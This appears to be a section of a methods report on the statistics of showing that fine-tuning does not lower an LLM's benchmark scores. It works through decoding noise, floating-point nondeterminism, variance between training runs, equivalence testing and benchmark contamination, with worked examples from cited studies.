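*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) fits a model of question difficulty to several benchmarks. In that model, the average per-question variance from sampling answers is half of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), or 0.12 for a language model that scores 40 or 60 per cent. One run on 30 items then has a standard deviation of √(0.12/30) = 0.063, or 6.3 points.

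When two models are compared with one run each, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 8.9 points. If fine-tuning had lowered the model's expected score on these 30 questions by five points, the fine-tuned model would still score at least as well as the original about one time in three. The problem is worse if a developer tests the fine-tuned model five times and reports only the best result, which raises its score by about seven points on average, more than the five points lost.

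Averaging several runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this short, which reduces it from 6.3 points to 2.0. With 32 runs it falls to 1.1. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned models to imitate their own majority answers and scored each checkpoint on 32 answers per question. They also scored three checkpoints under three different sampling seeds each, without retraining, and the averages on AIME 2024 had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but these values are consistent with the predicted 1.1 points.

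Researchers average published scores over very different numbers of runs. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey of reasoning models, the number ranged from 1 to 64 for AIME scores.

Agents' scores on long tasks also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran software agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies an average *p*(1 − *p*) of about 0.11 per task, where *p* is the agent's chance of solving the task. The scores vary less than on AIME because SWE-bench Verified has more tasks. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts it would solve 52.9 per cent at least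 once, but only 15.5 per cent every time.

### Rounding errors at temperature zero

According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the commercial services that run language models give varying answers even when the temperature is set to zero. Many developers use this setting in the hope of getting the same answer every time, but rounding causes the answers to vary.

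Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format in common use for language models. Just above 1, the values BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds the small numbers to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

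The order of addition depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The order also depends on the type and number of processors. The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change the text, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, a model gave "have" a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. In another run on the same question, "know" was more likely, and the rest of the answer changed.

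Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, more than 90 per cent of the answers to MATH-500 differed at some point between combinations. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 points on MATH-500 and 9.15 on AIME 2024. The AIME figure is the source of the often-quoted "up to 9%", but it comes from only 12 scores and is compatible with a true value of 6.5 points, about the same as for ordinary sampling. Two models that don't write long reasoning before answering had standard deviations below two points on AIME.

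More precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the problem. In FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2 per cent of the reasoning model's MATH-500 answers diverged and its AIME score never changed, but FP32 doubles the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines instead rewrote the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, repeating only the last step of the calculation in FP32 when two tokens are nearly tied. On one type of processor, this raised the share of outputs that were identical in two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit vanished with batches of eight or more.

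Rounding seems to add little variation when developers sample answers at random. Yuan and colleagues also sampled 16 answers per AIME question and compared the average scores across six hardware and batch settings. In BF16, the standard deviations were 1.7 and 1.5 points for the two reasoning models. With 64 answers per question, they were 0.4 and 0.9. The formula above predicts 1.6 points for 16 answers and 0.8 for 64 from random sampling alone, so rounding errors probably lead the model to a different set of random answers without making them better or worse on average. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the variation largely to limited precision and advise more runs for 16-bit formats.

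Chance may also explain much of the evidence that some computers give systematically higher scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found gaps of up to eight points on AIME 2024 when they ran the same model on five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. But if the clusters were identical, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by four or five points. Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same machines is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and rules out differences between machines as an explanation for a change in score.

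### Separating the two kinds of noise

The questions on a benchmark are a sample, and so are the model's answers. Wang, a researcher at Meta, separates their effects with a standard result in probability:

total variance = item-sampling variance + decoding variance

For one model, the item-sampling variance reflects how much its chance of success differs from question to question. In a paired comparison, it reflects how much the *change* in that chance differs. Suppose each model answers each of *N* items *K* times. Let *V* be the variance of the true change across items, and let *W* be the average *p*(1 − *p*) for each model. Then

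standard error of the loss = √( ( *V* + ( *W* before + *W* after ) / *K* ) / *N* )

More answers per item reduce the part that contains *W*. Only more items can reduce the part that contains *V*.

Wang illustrates the gains on HumanEval's 164 problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest difference significant at 0.05 (points) |
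|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

These are thresholds for the observed difference. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time.

Averaging helps so much because decoding noise usually exceeds item-sampling noise in paired comparisons, as Wang found across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Pairing removes most of the effect of difficulty, but the two models' answers are sampled independently, so their decoding noise doesn't cancel. On MATH-500, the standard error from item sampling was typically less than half the standard error from decoding. It was only about a sixth in one comparison on SWE-bench Verified between two training runs that started from the same checkpoint,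 which is a closer parallel to fine-tuning. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

The same approach could help in the 100-item example, where the variance per item was about 0.12. If *W* is 0.05 for each model, that leaves 0.02 for *V*. With ten answers per question from each model, the standard error would fall from 3.46 points to √((0.02 + 0.10/10)/100), or 1.7 points. If the average loss were still two points, the upper limit on the loss would be 4.8, and the fine-tuned model would pass with a margin of five. The developer would need 1,000 answers from each model but no new questions.

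Wang also found that, with one answer sampled per question, the total variance of a paired difference is close to accuracy × (1 − accuracy) on many benchmarks. At 70 per cent accuracy that is 0.21, which corresponds to a discordance of about 21 per cent. This is well above the 12 per cent that Singh found under compression, so a developer who plans to sample one answer per question should probably assume the higher rate.

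Lowering the temperature does not necessarily reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found mostly decoding noise at temperature 0.8 and mostly item-sampling noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Even greedy decoding doesn't remove the effect of chance, because it gives the same answers only while the weights stay the same, and fine-tuning changes them. A small, harmless change to the weights can tip many near-ties between tokens, making some answers wrong and others right. Rerunning the test would give identical scores, so it wouldn't reveal this effect.

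A model can also score lower with greedy decoding than it would in normal use. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4 per cent of its tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of one percentage point at both temperatures. A developer should test both models at the temperature people will use.

Some users sample several answers to a question and take the most common one, and fine-tuning can affect the accuracy of that majority answer differently from average accuracy. Gkountouras and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on 83 others. Its average accuracy rose from 67.6 to 68.2 per cent, but its majority-answer accuracy fell from 86.8 to 79.5 per cent, a loss of six questions. They caution that majority scores on so few questions are noisy.

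### These items or all such items

With enough runs, a developer can learn almost exactly how a model performs on the 30 questions of one AIME, and so whether its average accuracy on them fell. But more runs can't show whether the model would have lost more on 30 other questions of the same kind.

In another comparison by Gkountouras and colleagues, a checkpoint they had trained on 339 mathematics problems scored 9.2 points higher than the original on AIME 2024, with 32 answers per question from each model. For those 30 questions alone, decoding noise makes the estimate uncertain by about three points either way. Their 95 per cent interval, which also treats the questions as a sample, is wider, running from 2.8 to 16.7 points. Its width implies that *V* is about 0.03. The next table uses that value and a *W* of 0.12 for each model to give the smallest margin at which a fine-tune with no average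 loss would have an 80 per cent chance of passing a non-inferiority test.

| Answers per question from each model | Standard error, these 30 questions (points) | Standard error, all such questions (points) | Smallest margin, these 30 questions (points) | Smallest margin, all such questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 22.2 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
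| 32 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.9 |

With one answer per question, decoding noise is nearly three times as large as item-sampling noise, in line with Wang's finding. With 32 answers per question, item-sampling noise is larger, and sampling more answers adds little precision to a claim about all such questions. A light fine-tune that affected every question about equally would have a smaller *V* and could support a tighter margin, but the developer would have to estimate *V* from the data.

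Answers to the same question are correlated because they share its difficulty. With the variances assumed here, the correlation is 0.5. By the formula for grouped items, 32 answers to each of 30 questions are therefore equivalent to 960/(1 + 31 × 0.5), or about 58, independent questions. For a single model with 40 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 6.4 points. Treating all 960 answers as independent would give √(0.4 × 0.6/960), or 1.6 points, which is a quarter of the correct value. Correlation between answers reduces the precision of paired comparisons less, because much of the difficulty cancels. In the table's example, 32 answers to each of 30 questions give about the same precision for a paired comparison as single answers to 216 questions.

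The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to average the scores of each model's answers to each question, subtract one model's average from the other's for each question, and calculate the standard error from the 30 differences. That standard error includes both kinds of noise, so there is no need to separate them.

Wang accepts that decoding noise is sometimes the only noise that matters, as in a driving theory test whose questions are all published. A company that cares only about a fixed list of tasks could also reasonably ignore item-sampling noise. But a claim that fine-tuning preserved mathematical ability covers more than the 30 questions tested. The fixed set can be enough to show damage, because if accuracy on those questions fell by more than decoding noise can explain, the model got worse at something, whatever happened on other questions.

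People confuse the two targets even on well-known benchmarks. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, because its confidence intervals reflect only decoding noise. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and the leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, treated the tasks as a sample, recalculated the uncertainty, and found that 24 of 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

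### Memory limits and other differences in infrastructure

An agent's score also depends on the computer where it carries out its task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The model scored six points higher with no limits than under strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts, a statistically significant difference. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors was 5.8 per cent under strict enforcement and 0.5 per cent with no limits.

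Most of the gain came from tasks that the model could solve only with generous resources. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors to 2.1 per cent but barely raised the score, since most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits then added almost four points, because the model could install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts each.

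Averaging can't correct such a difference if the original model always runs with more memory than the fine-tuned one. Giving both models the same limits makes the comparison fair, but the measured loss may still depend on what those limits are. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others implement the mathematics themselves. If fine-tuning led a model to install the packages instead of implementing the mathematics, it would fail the task under tight limits but might still pass under generous ones.

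Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it did not measure this. It recommends spreading runs over several days. For a before-and-after comparison, alternating between the two models would keep a slow day from affecting only one of them. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the configurations are documented and match. Without such configurations, a two-point loss from fine-tuning would be hard to rule out.

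Developers can avoid much of this by retesting the original model instead of copying its score from a leaderboard. The benchmark may have changed since that score was published. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 tasks, and some of the largest rises in pass rates came from tasks that agents had previously failed because of mismatched resources. A fine-tuned model tested on version 2.1 could therefore match the original's score on version 2.0 even if it had become less capable.

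## Variation between training runs

Sampling enough answers from one checkpoint lets a developer measure its benchmark performance quite precisely, but does not show how another run of the same training would have turned out. The claim that fine-tuning did not reduce a model's capabilities can refer to that checkpoint or to the fine-tuning method in general. A claim about the method needs evidence from several training runs.

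Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 new versions of BERT, an early language model, to distinguish results that hold for the training procedure from results that hold only for particular weights. The versions differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. Most published results about BERT had come from a few released checkpoints, and nobody knew which of them held for the training procedure.

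The random seed for a fine-tuning run sets the order of the training examples. It also sets the starting values of any small sets of weights that the developer adds and trains instead of the whole model. *Training-run variance* is the resulting variation between checkpoints made with the same recipe.

### Repeating the test and repeating the training

Repeating an evaluation on one checkpoint does not measure variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation seeds, which determine the answers sampled from a fixed checkpoint, from training seeds, which determine the checkpoint that training produces. The paper's method teaches a model to solve hard problems from lightly corrected versions of its own failed attempts. Three training runs on mathematics produced checkpoints that scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 per cent on MATH-500,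 while sampling new answers from a single checkpoint typically moved its score by only about 0.6 points. Repeated tests of the best checkpoint alone could therefore have given a very small margin of error without revealing that another run would score 31 per cent.

Smaller differences can still reverse a conclusion. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on those of its own solutions whose answer matched the majority of its attempts. Three runs with different seeds changed its accuracy on 175 mathematics problems by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. With 128 sampled answers per problem, decoding noise could explain only a fraction of a point. A group that trained once would have reported an improvement or a regression, depending on the seed. A related method, which kept only solutions with the correct answer, raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 6.9 points in all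 three runs. Xu and colleagues recommend training with at least three seeds and scoring every run on the same problems.

### Three runs of a Greek fine-tune

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed. They blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more versions of it. They then retrained one Qwen model twice more, changing only the seed, and tested each checkpoint on 1,000 questions with greedy decoding.

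| Seed | Score | Logic questions only | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point spread between training runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe that had been inferred from single runs. For example, training on examples chosen for the quality of their reasoning gave a score only half a point higher than training on the same number of examples chosen at random. One accuracy effect remained credible, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of recipe, because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

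The original model scored 77.2 on this test. Depending on the seed, a developer who trained once would have measured a loss of 1.0, 8.5 or 0.8 points. The average loss is 3.4 points, but with only three runs its 95 per cent upper limit is 10.8. The study therefore can't rule out that the recipe lowers the score by ten points on average.

Much of the low score came from the logic questions, and some of it may not reflect a loss of reasoning. One change of seed reduced the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default guess. Other properties were much more stable across the three seeds. All three checkpoints reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

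### Separating runs from items

Knopov and Shvai provide a model for this problem with two levels, runs and items. They treat the score of one training run as the sum of three parts: the method's average score, a deviation for that run, and a deviation that depends on the test items. If σ² is the variance between runs and *v* is the variance from items, and every run gets its own fresh set of items, then

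variance of one run's score = σ² + *v*

standard error of the average over *n* runs = √((σ² + *v*)/*n*)

Adding items to the benchmark reduces only *v*. Once *v* is small compared with σ², more items barely help, and the developer has to train more checkpoints.

Researchers normally test every run on the same benchmark, so an unusually hard set of items lowers all the scores together and doesn't add to the spread between them. Knopov and Shvai show that researchers then need only the observed standard deviation between runs, *s*, to judge the method's average score on that benchmark. Adding a separate term for items would needlessly raise the requirement on SST-2, a test with 872 sentences, from 5 runs per method to 20.

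Comparing several training runs on one benchmark supports a conclusion only about that benchmark. If a fine-tuning method makes the model worse at one kind of question, and the benchmark happens to contain few questions of that kind, the scores from every run will understate the damage in the same way. Adding runs doesn't reduce this error, and it doesn't show up in the spread between runs.

In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two ways to train an image model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.008, nearly as large as the margin of 0.01. Two runs per method therefore had little chance of demonstrating equivalence. Demonstrating it would have taken twelve runs per method if the true difference were zero, and about 42 if it were the observed 0.0056. Even the figure of twelve is very rough, because two runs per method are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. The plausible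 range is from four into the thousands.

### The number of runs when the original model is fixed

Knopov and Shvai compare two methods whose results both vary from run to run. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model has an easier task, because the original weights stay the same and only the fine-tuned side varies. If the developer measures the original's score precisely, the standard error of the average loss is *s*/√*n*. Their formula for the number of runs then becomes

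*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *s*² / *m*²

for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true average loss is zero. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points and a margin of five points, this gives 8.56 × 19.4/25 = 6.6, or seven runs. If the original side varied as much, the developer would need 14 runs on each side. For non-inferiority, 0.842 replaces 1.28 and five runs are enough.

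These figures assume that *s* is known. When the developer estimates it from a handful of runs, the test has to use the *t* distribution to allow for the extra uncertainty. The requirements then rise to nine runs for equivalence and seven for non-inferiority. The next table applies this correction to other cases, with a minimum of five runs because Knopov and Shvai found their formula unreliable for fewer than five.

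| Standard deviation between runs (points) | Non-inferiority, 5-point margin | Equivalence, 5-point margin | Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | Equivalence, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 4.4 | 7 | 9 | 32 | 44 |
| 6.1 | 11 | 15 | 60 | 82 |

The standard deviation varies too much between tasks and recipes for a developer to use a figure from another study. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 versions of BERT, all fine-tuned with the same settings, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points on one language test with 9,815 items and 6.1 points on another with 277. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated two fine-tuning recipes and tested both on trivia questions. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs of one recipe and 1.6 points over four runs of the other. Manzoni's OLMoE runs varied too much on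 Spider for a two-point margin but were consistent enough on GSM8K for a one-point margin.

A pilot can provide an estimate of the standard deviation between runs, but a small pilot's estimate is imprecise. The Greek study's three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, which by the simple formula means between 2 and 263 runs for a five-point margin. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, and tested this advice on a public collection of 1,000 small image networks trained with different seeds. Experiments designed from a pilot's estimated spread demonstrated equivalence only 60 to 66 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 80, because most pilots underestimated the spread. Planning for the upper end of an 80 per cent confidence bound raised the success rate to between 78 and 80 per cent, but required about one and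 a half times as many runs.

Even a successful test measures only the average loss. If that average is zero and the standard deviation across runs is 4.4 points, about one run in eight will lose more than five points. Someone who plans to use the method once may care more about this risk than about the average, so a paper should report the score of every run.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. Two of the Greek runs scored about 76 and one about 69, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Knopov and Shvai warn that if a small share of runs fails badly, five runs will often include no failure, and the equivalence test will then be too easy to pass. Eight runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31 per cent, by the exact formula given earlier for unchanged items.

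The runs also have to repeat every random step that the claim covers. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* varied the seed only in the last stage of one recipe, starting each run from the same partly trained model, and notes that the result leaves out variation from the earlier stages. Similarly, several fine-tunes of one original model support a claim only about the method applied to that model, because other original models might respond differently.

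### Eight runs of preference training

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) is one of the few studies to combine repeated training with an equivalence test and a margin set in advance. (This is a different Yuan from the lead author of the work on rounding errors.) The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An extra term in the training objective kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

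Most of the 549 training pairs contrasted a detailed answer about a company's financial filing with a shorter version that lacked the numbers and dates. The rest contrasted the right software tool for a request with a wrong one. Yuan trained eight checkpoints from the same starting model and tested each on three tasks of 160 items:

- *Extraction*: find the company's stock symbol, the section and the date in a passage and write them in a fixed format.
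- *JSON*: write a correctly structured request to a software tool.
- *Routing*: assign a query to one of five categories by writing its label.

The margin was five percentage points, or eight items. For a task to pass, the 90 per cent interval calculated from the variation between runs had to lie within the margin, as did the interval calculated from the variation between items. At least seven of the eight runs also had to score within five points of the starting model, which partly addresses the risk that a single run goes badly.

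| Task | Accuracy before | Average after | Change | 90% interval from runs | 90% interval from items | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed, and its intervals exclude an average loss of more than about two points. A single run could have shown either a loss or a gain, since the eight results ranged from a loss of 3.75 points to a gain of 2.5. Any single run would have revealed the damage to routing, where losses ranged from 16.9 to 45 points. Partway through training, the model often invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" instead of choosing one of the five. Yuan suggests that training on long, detailed answers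 may conflict with a task that requires only a label, but says that three tasks can't establish the cause.

### Why both intervals have to pass

JSON would have passed if the interval had accounted only for variation between runs. Such an interval treats the 160 items as fixed, so it describes the recipe's average loss if Yuan trained many more checkpoints and tested them on the same items. The eight runs agreed fairly closely, with losses between 1.9 and 6.3 points.

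The eight runs agreed partly because they failed on the same items. Together they lost 45 answers and gained none, and all 45 losses fell on 17 items. Five items, including one that seven of the eight checkpoints got wrong, accounted for 28 of the losses. Another set of 160 questions might contain more or fewer of these vulnerable items. Training more checkpoints wouldn't show which, but the interval from items includes this uncertainty, and its lower end is a loss of 5.31 points.

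Yuan calculated the interval from items by averaging the eight results for each item and then resampling the 160 averages. If we treated all 1,280 answers as independent, the interval would run from about −4.4 to −2.7, and JSON would appear to pass easily. The repeated failures on the same items roughly double the standard error.

The interval calculated from items leaves out variation between training runs, because it treats these eight checkpoints as the only ones. A researcher can calculate it from a single checkpoint, but it can't show how the next training run would score. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake, ignoring variation between items. It tested one model three times with different seeds and found standard deviations below half a point, but notes that this can't show whether two models differ, because the items stayed the same.

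Requiring both intervals to pass is still a weaker test than using a single interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues calculate such an interval by resampling the runs and the items together. For Yuan's results, adding the two variances gives a rough equivalent. The interval becomes −2.4 to +1.3 for extraction and −5.4 to −1.6 for JSON, so neither verdict changes. With very few runs, joint resampling can greatly understate the uncertainty. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations with two runs per method, a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true difference only 84 per cent of the time.

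The JSON result also depends on a generous five-point margin. The starting model got two of the 160 items wrong, while the fine-tuned checkpoints averaged between seven and eight errors, almost four times as many. This would be true even if the whole interval had fallen within the margin.

### A false collapse that eight runs could not correct

Extraction nearly produced a badly wrong result. About halfway through training, the eight checkpoints averaged 61.6 per cent with a scorer that required an exact match with the answer key. Many of the rejected answers were right but in a different form, such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". When Yuan accepted equivalent forms, the average was 98.8 per cent. Averaging over eight runs couldn't remove this error because all eight used the same scorer.

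Yuan discovered the problem in pilot runs with two seeds and settled on the new scoring rule before training with the other six. This order matters because a researcher who relaxes the scoring after seeing a bad final result could hide a real loss of capability. The verdicts are the same for the six later seeds alone. However, the dated plans became public only after the experiments, so readers have to trust the dates in Yuan's records.

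Yuan trained only 0.034 per cent of one small model's parameters, on artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart, and tested three tasks with rigid answer formats, none of which involved safety or refusals. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on example answers about financial filings, so the results don't include any capability it lost then. The results show that one recipe can preserve one skill and badly damage another, but they don't give a general figure for the alignment tax.

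### Developers who can train only once

A developer of frontier models might object that they can't meet this standard. Repeating the full fine-tuning of a very large model could be extremely expensive, and users will only receive one checkpoint.

The objection is right that users are affected only by losses in the checkpoint they use, not by losses that other training runs might have produced. The developer can compare the original and released weights with the paired tests described earlier, which require enough items and sampled answers but only one training run. The report should then say that the released model showed no loss above the margin, without presenting this as a property of the safety method. The next release needs its own test, even if the training recipe stays the same.

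Some developers train several checkpoints and release the one that scores highest on a benchmark. This may well give users a better model, but its score is probably too high, because choosing the highest score also selects for luck on those items. A fair comparison with the original model needs items that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

The objection is weaker for researchers who recommend a method to others. Many of them train small sets of added weights on modest models and can afford to repeat the training. Xu and colleagues list the cost of their additional training seeds as $282. A frontier developer could also repeat the recipe on a smaller model, although results might vary by a different amount at full size.

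A substitute that requires no extra training is to measure how much scores fluctuate near the end of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models from scratch, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between runs also fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of one run. This fluctuation statistically accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights, and 86 per cent for noise from data order. Measuring it could help a developer avoid the noisiest benchmarks. But Heineman and colleagues studied initial training, and the same relationship may not hold for fine-tuning. Even if scores are stable at the end of one good run, another seed could still produce a checkpoint like the one that scored 31 per cent on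 MATH-500.

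## Contamination, ceilings and tests that cannot show a loss

A model may have lost ability even if the developer trains eight checkpoints, samples many answers to every question and gets a narrow interval around zero for the change in score. Measuring the score more precisely doesn't help if it would have stayed the same whatever happened to the model. The claim of no capability loss therefore needs its fourth premise, that the test could have shown a loss.

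### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators call this property *assay sensitivity*. The international guideline on control groups, published in the United States by the FDA, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference between treatments demonstrates that a trial has this ability. A non-inferiority trial can succeed without it, because two drugs also look alike when neither worked. For example, patients who hardly take their pills will do about as well on a useless drug as on a good one.

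A company can support a claim of assay sensitivity indirectly, by showing that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones and that it ran the new trial equally well. This is difficult for conditions such as depression and anxiety, where drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. The more direct method is to add a group of patients who receive a treatment with a known effect.

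Showing that fine-tuning caused no regression is most like showing in a trial that a drug does not cause some side effect. Equal rates of the side effect on the drug and a placebo are reassuring only if the trial would have detected a difference. According to the guideline, such a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause the side effect. The equivalent for a benchmark is to include a model that has certainly lost some capability.

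According to the guideline, a company that hopes to find no difference also has much less incentive to avoid mistakes that would hide one than a company that hopes to find a difference. The same is true of a developer choosing a benchmark to show that fine-tuning caused no loss.

### What memorised answers do to a measured loss

Contamination can make a benchmark insensitive to a loss of capability. If the training data included an item or a close copy of it, the model may answer from memory. Suppose a model answers half of a benchmark's items from memory, all correctly, and works out the other half, getting 60 per cent of those right. Its score is 80 per cent. The table shows three possible effects of fine-tuning on that score.

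| Effect of fine-tuning | Items answered from memory | Accuracy on the other items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill declines, memory stays | 50%, then 50% | 60%, then 50% | 80%, then 75% |
| Skill declines, new training data include more of the items | 50%, then 60% | 60%, then 50% | 80%, then 80% |
| Skill stays, memory fades | 50%, then 40% | 60%, then 60% | 80%, then 76% |

A ten-point loss of skill can thus look like five points or like nothing, and a model that lost no skill can appear to have regressed. When memory stays the same and covers a share *c* of the items,

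measured loss = (1 − *c*) × true loss

Adding more items of the same kind does not change *c*, so the measured loss converges on the wrong value. The next table shows the results of a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin for a model whose skill has fallen by eight points. It assumes that, among the items the model has to work out, fine-tuning changed 10 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right.

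| Items | Chance of passing if the model memorised none | Chance of passing if it memorised half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | 99% |

On the contaminated benchmark, the model appears to have lost four points. Because that loss is within the margin, making the benchmark longer increases the chance of wrongly concluding that fine-tuning did not reduce the model's capabilities.

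A developer who knew which items were contaminated could drop them. In the 100-item example, with scores of 71 and 69, suppose the model had memorised 50 of the questions. All 12 changes would then have occurred among the other 50, where the observed loss would be four points and its upper limit would be 15.4 points instead of 7.7.

### Evidence from mathematics benchmarks

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for memorization. They gave models the first 60 per cent of a problem's text and counted how often a model reproduced the rest word for word.

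| Benchmark | Items | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right final answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems. It completed none of the problems from AIME 2025 or the new LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after its release. These figures may understate the share of contaminated items, because a model can memorise an answer without memorising the exact wording of the question.

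These completion rates describe a single model and don't show how fine-tuning changes a score. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. They assigned the rewards at random, so the model could not learn any mathematics from them. Its accuracy still rose noticeably, while Llama's barely changed or fell.

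Much of Qwen's gain came from getting used to the chat format of the prompts, since the original model did better without it. But on arithmetic problems generated by a program after Qwen's release, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, while correct rewards brought a steady one. This comparison is imperfect because the reward rules also differed between the two kinds of problem. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization explanation by comparing the same Qwen model before and after training with spurious rewards. The model's recall of MATH-500 improved, while its performance on LiveMathBench showed no real change. If training that teaches a model nothing can raise its score on a contaminated benchmark, that rise can also offset a real loss.

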